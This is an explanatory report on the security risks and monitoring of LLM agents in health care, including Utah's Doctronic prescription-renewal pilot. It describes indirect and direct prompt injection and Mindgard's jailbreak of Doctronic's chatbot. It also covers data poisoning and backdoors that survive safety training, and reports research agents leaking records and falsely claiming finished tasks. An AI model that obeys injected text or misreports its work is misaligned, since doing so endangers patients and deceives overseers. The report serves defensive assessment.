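# Security monitoring and assessment of LLM agents in health care and the biomedical industry

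## LLM agents in health care and how they can fail

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. An LLM agent is a system in which the model also chooses and carries out steps by calling other software. Hospitals, clinics, health technology companies and drug makers now use agents to read patient records, exchange messages with patients and prepare orders for tests and medicines. Their security staff need to know how an attacker could misuse an agent, and their clinicians how often it makes mistakes. The main ways to find out are to assess the agent's security before use and monitor it once it is in use.

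Agents differ from two older kinds of medical software. A prediction model, such as a score for the risk of kidney injury, takes a fixed set of measurements and returns a number, so its designers can list every input it accepts. A chatbot takes and returns free text, and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent also takes free text, often from people outside the hospital, but its output can be a tool call, which is a request for another program to do something such as read a chart, send a message or draft an order. An agent's mistakes can therefore take effect before anyone has read its output.

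Research has developed medical LLM agents' ability to advise more than their ability to act. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of these agents published between October 2023 and June 2025. About 76% of the studies had fully integrated an outside source of knowledge, but about 59% had no working function for treatment planning or prescribing. Products have since advanced, so much of the published evidence predates the agents that now draft orders.

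### The parts of an agent

A hospital heart clinic might use an agent to handle referral letters from family doctors. The agent reads each letter, looks up the patient in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores a provider's patient records, and drafts orders for a cardiologist to sign. It can also reply to the referring doctor.

The model usually runs on the servers of the company that developed it. A second company, the product vendor, writes standing instructions that describe the task and its limits. The agent also uses retrieved documents (the referral letter, earlier notes, the hospital's prescribing guideline) and a memory that carries information from one step or session to the next. Its tools are the programs it can call, and its credentials are the accounts and keys that give it access to those programs. The model may fail to follow an instruction to open only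 the referred patient's chart, but a credential that opens only that chart keeps the limit in place even when the model errs.

For each letter, the vendor's software joins the instructions and documents into one long text and passes it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the software runs the call, adds the result to the text and passes the text back to the model for the next step. This repeats until the draft orders are ready.

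### Five failures in one clinic

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types to the model, and indirect when the text arrives inside a document or message that the agent reads. For example, an attacker could place instructions to the agent in a letter where a human reader would overlook them. The model would read them along with the medical history, and its next tool call could follow the attacker's instructions instead of the clinic's. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, warn that imported clinical notes could carry such text into a hospital's documentation software. Images can carry it too. In the system card (a published test report) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, the model developer Anthropic counts any agent as exposed if it can both read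 private data and act for its user. The referral agent does both, and it receives messages from strangers every day.

The second failure is sending a record to the wrong place. For example, the agent replies to a family doctor and attaches another patient's summary. That summary is protected health information (PHI), which is health information that identifies a person and is covered by the US privacy law HIPAA. The cause could be a hidden instruction, two doctors with the same surname, or a memory that carries details over from the previous patient. These cases can look alike in the log because in each one a valid account used a permitted tool to send a message to the wrong address.

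An agent can also make medication errors without an attacker. It may draft a dose in milligrams when the letter gives it in micrograms, or copy a medicine that the patient stopped last year. Whether the error harms the patient depends on what happens next. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, trace such events through five stages: a weakness in the data or design, the model's faulty output, the response of the staff, the resulting change in care, and the harm. The cardiologist's signature belongs to the third stage and does not always stop an error. In one randomised study of 457 clinicians that they cite, systematically biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. In 16 Kenyan clinics, reviewers found actively harmful LLM recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial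 with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse event that its investigators attributed to the tool. Harmful output is well documented, but how often it injures patients is unknown.

The model itself can also change without the clinic's knowledge. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses the term "service drift" for changes in behaviour that occur because the provider has updated the model unannounced. Zhang (2026) recalls in *Same Name, Moving Target* that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions, both sold under the same name. The referral agent might draft sound orders in a spring trial and worse ones in summer, even if the hospital changes none of its own systems.

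A provider can also send only some requests to a different model. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, typed 500 common health questions into Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its safety filter sent 243 of them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, including 32 of the 36 about cancer. They took the questions in alphabetical order, not at random, and did not record whether the older model's answers were worse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a newer arrangement in which flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. In the June test, a notice appeared on the screen when the model switched, but no one watches a screen for an agent, so its software must record which model answered.

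The fifth failure is an outage. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. The same day, Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, and dates the return of Fable 5 to 1 July. Few hospitals can have depended on a model that was three days old, but a clinic that sends all its letters through one model needs a backup, even if it is only a clerk working on paper.

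### Why a model does not separate instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which has largely been solved. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers now send the command and the form's contents separately, so the database cannot execute the contents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) explains why this fix does not work for language models. A model receives one sequence of text and predicts its continuation, and nothing in that process marks one part as a command and another as material to work on.

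Developers label each part of the text to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give some labels more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether these labels govern what happens inside a model. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when every passage carried the user's label. In this test, style affected the model's internal activity more than the labels did. The same measure also predicted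 how often attacks on agents would work. In a clinic, a passage in a letter can therefore gain the authority of a trusted speaker by sounding like one, even when the software has correctly labeled the letter as an outside document.

This weakness can cause failures even when nobody intends harm. *The Curse of Helpfulness (2026)* describes harmless stray text that resembles an instruction, such as to-do notes and formatting hints, as a frequent source of real failures. For example, if the letter includes a reminder for the family doctor's secretary to repeat a blood test, the agent could draft an order for the test.

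Opinions differ on how permanent the problem of prompt injection is. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models (2026)* proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The proof does not cover other designs, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities (2026)* lists some candidates, including text regions that cannot issue commands and a separate program that decides which content may authorise an action. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) considers general prevention impossible but notes that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

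Until designs change, the more dependable protection is outside the model. David C recommends that an agent processing text from some party have no more privileges than that party has. A family doctor cannot browse the hospital's records, so the component that reads the doctor's letter should not be able to either. The clinic could let one component extract a name, a date of birth and a reason for referral chosen from a fixed list, and let another, which never sees the letter, open the chart. That would block most hidden commands. It would not protect against a false statement in the letter, and the agent would lose some of the ability to read freely that made it useful.

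### Attackers and accidents

A security failure occurs when an adversary finds and exploits a weakness. A safety failure, as hospitals use the term, is an error that arises in ordinary use. Both can cause the same injury, but their risks are calculated differently. If the agent makes a dosing error in one letter out of 200, a clinic that handles 1,000 letters a month can expect about five such errors and plan its checks accordingly. If instead one hostile letter in 200 succeeds, and each attempt has an independent chance, a sender who tries 100 letters will get at least one through with probability 1 − (199/200)^100, or about 39%. The sender can then reuse the letter that worked.

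Ordinary errors and attacks need different tests for the same reason. To measure ordinary errors, the clinic takes a representative sample of past letters and compares the agent's drafts with what cardiologists would have ordered. If 300 letters yield no dosing errors, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. But the sample probably contains no attacks, so this result doesn't measure the risk from attackers, who adapt their letters to the defences they meet. The clinic can test for that risk by red teaming, in which authorised people or programs act as attackers. Red teaming doesn't measure how often the agent makes ordinary errors, such as misreading a smudged decimal point, because its letters are written to deceive the agent and don't represent normal ones.

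### Assessment before use, monitoring during it

A security assessment is a review at one point in time of how a system could be attacked and how well its defences hold. For the referral agent, it would list everyone who can put text in front of the model, every tool and credential, and the worst result of each combination, then test the defences by red teaming. It can find an overly broad credential before any patient is exposed, but it cannot cover attacks nobody has thought of, and its results depend heavily on what kind of attacker is assumed. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give false security, and its own figures support this. Only 1.0% of attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 when given fifteen tries from a fixed collection, but without extra detectors, an adaptive attacker with 200 tries per scenario succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 coding scenarios.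 All of those successes came through the older model to which the product passes some requests, so a hospital that tests only one model could miss weaknesses in another that handles its requests.

Continuous monitoring is the regular collection and review of evidence about a system in use, with set limits that trigger action. *High Time for Pathology AI*, written for laboratories that examine tissue, advises departments to track inputs, clinically important errors, response time and availability, with one threshold for a warning and another for a stop. This can reveal an outage within minutes. It can also catch drift, which is a change in a system's performance over time caused by changes in the inputs, users, medical knowledge or model. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* separates vendor updates from changes in the laboratory's own equipment and patients, since the two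 may need different checks. Of the 49 studies that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed, about 98% described no means of detecting drift.

The main evidence of an attack is the audit log, which records who or what took each action, when, and on which data. David C suggests logging tool calls and possibly the model's full input and output, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed calls may give an early warning. The log can show that the agent drafted a dose of 5 milligrams, but a person or program has to compare the draft with the chart to tell that the dose should have been 0.5. Monitoring also detects harm too late to protect the first patient affected.

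### Threats over the life cycle and who must deal with them

Goh and colleagues divide threats into those that corrupt a model before deployment and those that exploit it afterwards. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or malicious material in the text from which a model learns. In one experiment they cite, medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training text made a model more likely to produce harmful medical statements. In another, 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's answers whenever a chosen phrase appeared. In model poisoning, an attacker directly alters the model's internal numbers, for instance in a model that anyone can download. Hospitals often prefer downloadable models because they can run them on their own machines and keep patient data in-house, but using these models opens another route of attack.

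Poisoned models can score normally on standard tests, and Goh and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which hidden behaviour survived later safety training. Goh and colleagues therefore want hospitals to verify where a model came from and test it for hidden triggers before clinical committees judge its medical performance. They also expect tests of extended clinical reasoning to expose tampering better than exam questions. That is doubtful for a model that misbehaves only when triggered, because a reasoning test without the trigger would not reveal the tampering.

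The proposed framework has four layers of protection after deployment: identity checks and limits on the number of requests, screening of inputs, a check of each tool call against a permitted list, and human approval of high-impact actions such as changing a record. The first layer does little against the poisoned referral letter, because the clerk who uploads it is a legitimate user. The second looks for known attack patterns, but David C cautions that an attacker can rephrase endlessly to avoid such a filter. Protection therefore depends mostly on the third layer, which applies least privilege (giving an agent only the access that its task needs), and on the fourth, which requires a cardiologist with enough time to read the draft. The paper acknowledges that no one has yet validated the framework in working hospitals.

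Their checklist also assigns duties, but it groups model developers with product vendors. The table lists them separately because they are usually different companies, and it adds the regulator's role from Sebin and Karaman Sebin.

| Who | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the training data and any changes to the model | Keep versions traceable; correct faults |
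| Product vendor | Restrict tools and access to the task | Screen inputs, filter outputs |
| Hospital | Verify the model's origin, test for hidden triggers, define permitted uses | Control access, keep logs, repeat tests, approve important actions |
| Regulator | Set legal requirements for privacy and medical devices | Follow incidents, recalls and version changes |

The checklist does not require anyone to tell the hospital when the model changes after deployment. Sebin and Karaman Sebin ask developers and hospitals to review a system after every change of model, data or version, and to restore the earlier version or suspend use if the system performs worse. A hospital can do its part of this review only if it knows about the change. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* reports that local teams often cannot reliably detect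 such changes, and recommends testing the system's behaviour from the outside. The heart clinic could do this by running the same set of old letters through the agent every week and comparing its orders with the agreed correct ones.

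## Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah has agreed to let an LLM agent renew prescriptions, at first with a doctor's approval and later without it, whereas the heart clinic's agent only drafts orders for a doctor to sign. The Utah agent belongs to Doctronic, a New York company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 6 January 2026) described the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country in which an AI system legally takes part in renewal decisions. Utah has published the contract, Doctronic's safety plan and the state's dispute with its own medical licensing board, so outsiders can check what monitoring the state asked for and what it got.

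### The agreement and the permitted drugs

A 2024 Utah law created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for a company while it tests a product. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. It runs for 12 months from the last signature, and Doctronic may ask for one extension of up to 12 more. Either the Office or Doctronic can end it at any time. While the agreement is in force, the state's licensing division does not enforce its rules on unlicensed practice against renewals that the agent authorises within the agreed plan. Injured patients keep their right to sue.

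The agent may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list also includes riskier drugs, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not renew controlled substances, start a drug or change a dose.

Doctronic's proposal, Schedule B of the agreement, describes the renewal process. The patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and drug, then queries Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records between US pharmacies and prescribers. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the agent asks the patient about the drug's purpose and effect, side effects, other medicines, allergies,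 and recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then applies clinical guidelines and sends either the renewal to a pharmacy or the case to a doctor. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The proposal offered little evidence about prescription renewals. It cited a study, co-written by Doctronic's two chief executives, in which the company's AI and the clinicians agreed on the treatment plan in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care visits. A renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the study cannot show how well an agent finds out about those changes.

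Doctors' review was therefore the main test, which the agreement divides into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors check every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Accounts of these phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions per drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

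### What the company must report and protect

Each month Doctronic must send the Office:

- the number of renewal requests that the agent accepted and the number it denied
- how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed
- user complaints, impact analyses and technology assessments
- trends that the company's own doctors have noticed
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, with identifying details removed
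- any other relevant information that the Office requests

The company must also report its benchmark results for each phase and any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". Doctronic may miss some harms because the agreement sets no schedule for contacting patients after a renewal. A patient who goes to a hospital with a bleed, for example, may never tell the company. The list also omits attempts to manipulate the agent and changes to the underlying model, both of which a security team would want reported.

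The cybersecurity clause requires Doctronic to keep test systems separate from live ones, maintain enough server and storage capacity to stay available, manage its technology assets throughout their life cycle, and use integrity checks on software, firmware and information. Doctronic must also follow general best practice and update its protections as threats change. Schedule B adds encryption, access controls, multi-factor authentication, audit logs, continuous security monitoring, and a commitment to log every decision point in the AI system.

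These requirements do not include independent adversarial testing. They protect the computers and stored data, and would be sensible for any online pharmacy. They do little against prompt injection, which an integrity check does not detect because the attack leaves the software unaltered. Under Schedule B, Doctronic promises automatic monitoring of the agent's answers, including a second language model that reviews every conversation, but the company runs this monitoring itself. The Office could still demand outside testing, because the agreement obliges Doctronic to adopt any further safeguards the Office prescribes.

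### Mindgard's report

Mindgard, a London company that sells security testing for AI, attacked Doctronic's chatbot uninvited in January 2026 and published its findings in March. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the chatbot tripled the usual dose of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, classed methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and repeated false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026) reports that it also disclosed some of its hidden standing instructions. Mindgard used direct prompt injection to get all of these results.

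Mindgard reported the flaws to Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the problem was resolved. On 27 January it wrote again that the flaws remained and that it would publish its findings. Doctronic closed that ticket too. The security report apparently went through ordinary customer support, but a clinic that reports a fault in an agent needs to reach someone who can fix it.

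The testers used the public chatbot, not the system that handles renewals in Utah. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told MedCity News that the Utah system, which is structured differently, identifies the drug from the patient's records, checks doses against outside clinical databases, and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. He argued that a user might persuade the chatbot to say it will raise a dose, but that this would not change the code that issues prescriptions. He added that the manipulation lasted for one session and affected no other user. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Garraghan attributed the weakness to language models in general, and Pavelle agreed.

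Pavelle's argument is convincing for the most alarming result. OxyContin is not on the fixed drug list, and a persuasive message cannot change that list or the prescription record because both are stored outside the model. But the agent also decides whether a renewal is still appropriate, which requires the model to interpret what the patient writes. If an attack made it approve a renewal it should have escalated, the request would still pass both checks, because the drug would be permitted and the dose would match the record. Mindgard did not show that such an attack works in the pilot. Doctronic has described other defences, including a second AI layer that monitors conversations for risky behaviour, but the description does not show how well they work.

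In the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* status update, about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use but judged that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". It also pointed to hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. Neither point covers an atypical user who wants a drug the system is allowed to renew. For example, a patient who cannot afford a clinic visit has a reason to deny a side effect, and doing so takes no technical skill.

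### Why a false note is worse than a false chat

Mindgard's researchers warned that a malicious user could influence medical summaries as well as refill recommendations. A manipulated chat mostly misleads the person who manipulated it, who knows what happened, but a manipulated summary can also mislead clinicians, since Doctronic's chatbot directs patients to doctors. If the summary lists a tripled dose as the patient's current one, a doctor who has not seen the conversation may accept it as medical history. Another clinician can copy the text into a later record, where it becomes a possible indirect prompt injection for any agent that reads it.

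Pavelle replied that a licensed doctor reviews every prescription nationwide before authorising it, and that controlled substances stay excluded whatever a generated note contains. This addresses the opioid case but not a note that falsely records no bleeding in a patient who takes apixaban. The reviewing doctor is supposed to catch such an error but relies mainly on information the agent has collected, so both the agent and the doctor could miss the bleeding.

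### The licensing board's request

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, in a letter with the names of 11 members, it recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The members argued that each refill is a clinical decision that requires checking for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In its proposal, Doctronic had described the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn, and had promised to share benchmark results with it.

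The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that the pilot already met the standard of care because several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and a doctor still approved every renewal. Officials invited the board to review the data with them, but objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

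The state's answer is reasonable for the first phase, because a doctor who must approve each renewal can stop a bad one. It applies less to the later phases, which were the purpose of the pilot and the board's real concern. In a joint letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians acknowledged the current review but objected to any plan for an AI system to approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also backed the board. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that Doctronic still expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the pilot was a doctor. The federal Food and Drug Administration had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

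### The first five months of results

Utah published its first results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommendations and judged 69% of the escalations appropriate. Of all cases, therefore, about 66% were renewal recommendations that doctors agreed with, and about 19% were escalations they judged appropriate.

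| Agent's decision | Doctor's view | Calculation | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 0.72 × 0.91 | 65.5% |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 0.72 × 0.09 | 6.5% |
| Escalate | Agreed | 0.28 × 0.69 | 19.3% |
| Escalate | Found it overcautious | 0.28 × 0.31 | 8.7% |

The doctor and the agent thus agreed on about 85% of requests. When the agent is too cautious, it takes up a doctor's time and delays the patient. In 6.5% of requests, however, a doctor wanted something more, such as a laboratory result, for a renewal that the agent would have sent to the pharmacy on its own in a later phase.

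A second doctor looked at these cases and usually thought the request for more information was unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. If that is a share of the recommended renewals, neither doctor found the renewal appropriate in the other 3%, or about 2% of all requests. But the procedure could only raise the agent's score, because the second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first doctor disagreed with the agent. A fairer test would also send a random sample of approved renewals to a second doctor, who might object to some of them.

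The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the licensing board summarised the early data differently, reporting that reviewers agreed with the agent as often as with each other. This comparison is useful because a human reviewer would not have scored 100% either. But it measures agreement, not how well the patients did. The agent and two doctors can all approve an unsafe renewal because none of them knows about last month's kidney test.

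The reviewers' monitoring also had limits. They were Doctronic employees, and they judged each renewal on what the agent had gathered, so they could notice a bad inference from the patient's answers more easily than a question the agent should have asked. A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may also lean towards it, as clinicians did in the study of biased AI advice that Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite. The pilot could measure these limits by having some doctors decide before they see the agent's recommendation, and by adding test cases with known errors to count how many the reviewers catch. The state has since started an independent evaluation of the reported data.

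### What 250 reviews can establish

By the spring status update, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreement cases at no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. Even if the doctors finish reviewing 250 renewals in one class of drug and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be above zero.

If each renewal independently has a probability p of containing a serious error, the probability of seeing none in n renewals is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. For 250 renewals:

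(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/250) ≈ 0.012

Finding no serious errors in 250 reviews therefore excludes, with 95% confidence, a serious error rate above about 1.2%. A rate just under that limit would mean nearly 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. Nobody has shown that the agent's rate is that high, but the review cannot rule it out. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of renewals reviewed, so the doctors would need about 3,000 renewals without a serious error to lower it to 0.1%.

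The number of reviews depends on whether the rule requires 250 patients in total or 250 prescriptions per class. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, so the per-class rule would produce 2,250 reviews, while the other would produce 250 across all classes. Only five of the 192 drugs belong to the class that prevents blood clots. If patients asked for all drugs equally often, that class would supply six or seven of the 250 requests. Reviews of cholesterol tablets and hay fever sprays provide almost no evidence about blood thinners, so the class has to be judged on its own few reviews. Even if seven reviews found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for that class would be about 35%.

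If doctors check all 1,000 further patients in the second phase, as the agreement requires, and again find nothing serious, the combined upper limit on the serious error rate falls to about 0.24%. If they check only a tenth of them, it falls to about 0.86%. In the third phase, small samples miss most individual errors. If 10,000 renewals include ten serious errors, a random 5% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them, and a 10% sample has about a 35% chance. Sampling can track the overall error rate over time, but dangerous drugs need a higher share of reviews than safe ones.

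These limits hold only if the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only four in five, the limit after 250 reviews rises from 1.2% to 1.5%. The agent must also stay the same. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been overcautious. That may well be good for patients, but reviews that found no serious errors before the change do not establish the error rate after it. TechTarget reports a related worry from Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, that once an AI system is in place, its vendor may make large changes with much less scrutiny than the original received.

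### Why the figure does not bound an attacker

As with the heart clinic's letters, the error rate in ordinary cases does not predict how often an attacker would succeed, because an attacker looks for cases that the reviews missed. Suppose that one in 100,000 conversations with ordinary patients would lead the agent to approve a renewal it should refuse. A set of 3,000 reviews would probably find no such error, but an attacker who found a conversation that worked could repeat it and succeed almost every time.

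The early reviews are even less informative about attacks because an attacker has little to gain from deceiving the agent while a doctor reads every request. A clean record from the first phase is therefore partly due to the doctors' presence. The incentive to attack grows in the third phase, when at least nine in ten renewals go out without a doctor's review.

The pilot has one advantage over the public chatbot, which is anonymous by default. Each patient must verify their identity, so repeated attacks can be traced and the company can block the account. This protection is weaker if the two systems share a model or instructions, because an attacker could practise on the public one. Outside testers could determine how much the systems have in common. They would need a copy of the pilot system and invented patients, and would count how often they could turn a case that required escalation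 into an approval. They should test the photograph and the imported records as well as the chat, because all three give the agent outside material.

### The May memorandum

The licensing board's criticism and pharmacists' concerns led to changes. On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) issued a memorandum on whether the agent should have access to a patient's EHR. A Surescripts record shows which drugs pharmacies have supplied, while an EHR can also show that a patient's kidneys are failing or that a hospital doctor stopped the drug last week.

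The Office considered requiring access or a free video visit, encouraging these but letting patients refuse, and changing nothing. It recommended the second option, under which Doctronic would record each patient's reason for refusing, mainly because other channels often work with no more information. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from dispensing records, and busy clinics often approve refills with little individual review. A requirement could also shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, who may need the service most. The Office conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, and that pharmacists and emergency doctors have other evidence, such as a face-to-face conversation.

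The Office's own proposals weaken its argument that EHR access matters less because the drug list excludes medicines that require routine laboratory monitoring. Later in the same memorandum, it proposed that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel should have current laboratory values on file, and that those on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. If those tests are necessary, the agent needs a dependable way to see the results. Access to records would also create a security risk, since free-text notes from other providers give the agent more outside text to read than a list of dispensed drugs does.

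The Office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and to have the agent ask every patient on the three anti-clotting drugs about bleeding before each refill. Any positive answer would send the case to a doctor. Required questions are better than a general instruction to be careful because a reviewer can check in the log that the agent asked each one.

Becker's Hospital Review had reported in January that Doctronic's malpractice insurance held the AI to a doctor's standard of accountability. But the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office also proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The slides for the licensing board later listed updated terms, stronger EHR requirements and the removal of one drug among the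 improvements to the pilot.

### The pilot in December 2026

The original 12 months ended on 24 October 2026. Earlier that month, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a doctor approving every renewal. On 4 November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the programme and dropped two drugs from the list. Public reports do not make clear whether the state formally extended the agreement, and they give no sign that the second phase has begun. The agent has therefore probably not yet renewed a prescription in Utah without a doctor's prior approval, although much of the January coverage described it as autonomous from the start.

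Utah has approved more pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a second renewal service, from August AI, which also screens patients for suicide risk. Another company, Nolla Health, may prescribe eight acne creams and gels to patients who have not had them before. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme.

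Nolla met the licensing board before its launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews, so the company no longer supplies all of its own examiners. Doctors will check the prescriptions for its first 100 patients before they are issued. If they find no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the serious error rate will be about 3%, which is easier to accept for an acne cream than for a blood thinner.

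## Securing nine AI agents at a health technology company

Doctronic's agreement with Utah lists its security measures in a few lines and does not explain how they would contain an agent taken over by an attacker. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) covers containment in detail, describing the defences around nine LLM agents at a health technology company whose subsidiaries supply hospital networks with clinical AI, note-taking software and systems for communicating with patients. The agents use Anthropic's Claude and run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to messaging channels, files, a memory and a command line. Their permitted connections include code repositories, project trackers and staff chat, so most of them probably do software and office work rather than patient care. They still matter to hospitals because an agent inside such a company may be able to reach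 systems that hold PHI.

### The threat model

Maiti based the threat model on *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with the same framework, OpenClaw. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to break six agents that had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted command-line access. Agents obeyed strangers, and one gave 124 email records to a person with no right to them. Another mistook an impostor for its owner after he changed his display name to match. Several reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Like other red teaming, the study does not show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

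Maiti sorts the dangers into six groups:

- exposed credentials, such as keys in files that other programs can read
- harmful commands that a manipulated agent runs on its own machine or against other agents
- data that leaves over the network
- injected instructions and false identities
- database queries that return more patient records than the task needs
- uneven configuration, where a protection on one machine is missing on another

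The company found two problems on its own machines. One agent's start-up file contained 12 keys to outside services, and the machines ran different versions of the same software.

### Four layers of defence

Maiti calls the design "zero trust". In older networks, a program could often reach other systems because it was inside the network. Under zero trust, location gives no access, and every request must be authenticated and authorised. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) explains that this is not enough for agents, because an agent with a valid identity can still act outside its task after hostile text has hijacked it. Zero trust therefore also needs least privilege, which leaves a hijacked agent able to do little.

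The design isolates each agent in a sandbox, which consists of a container with its own files and a program called gVisor that checks every request the container makes to the machine's operating system. If an injected instruction leads the agent to run a destructive command, the damage stays inside the container. The sandbox doesn't protect the files that the agent needs for its current task or stop the agent from misusing a tool it is allowed to use. The sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slows file reading by about 20–40%. Users would hardly notice these delays because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

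A separate program, the credential proxy, holds the agent's keys. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore cannot copy a key and use it elsewhere, but can still send requests through the proxy with all the agent's rights. The proxy limits the number, size and destination of requests, which would slow the theft of a whole database but would not stop the agent from opening one wrong chart. Maiti gives no figures for the proxy's cost. The agent also depends on the proxy to reach every outside service, so it stops working if the proxy fails.

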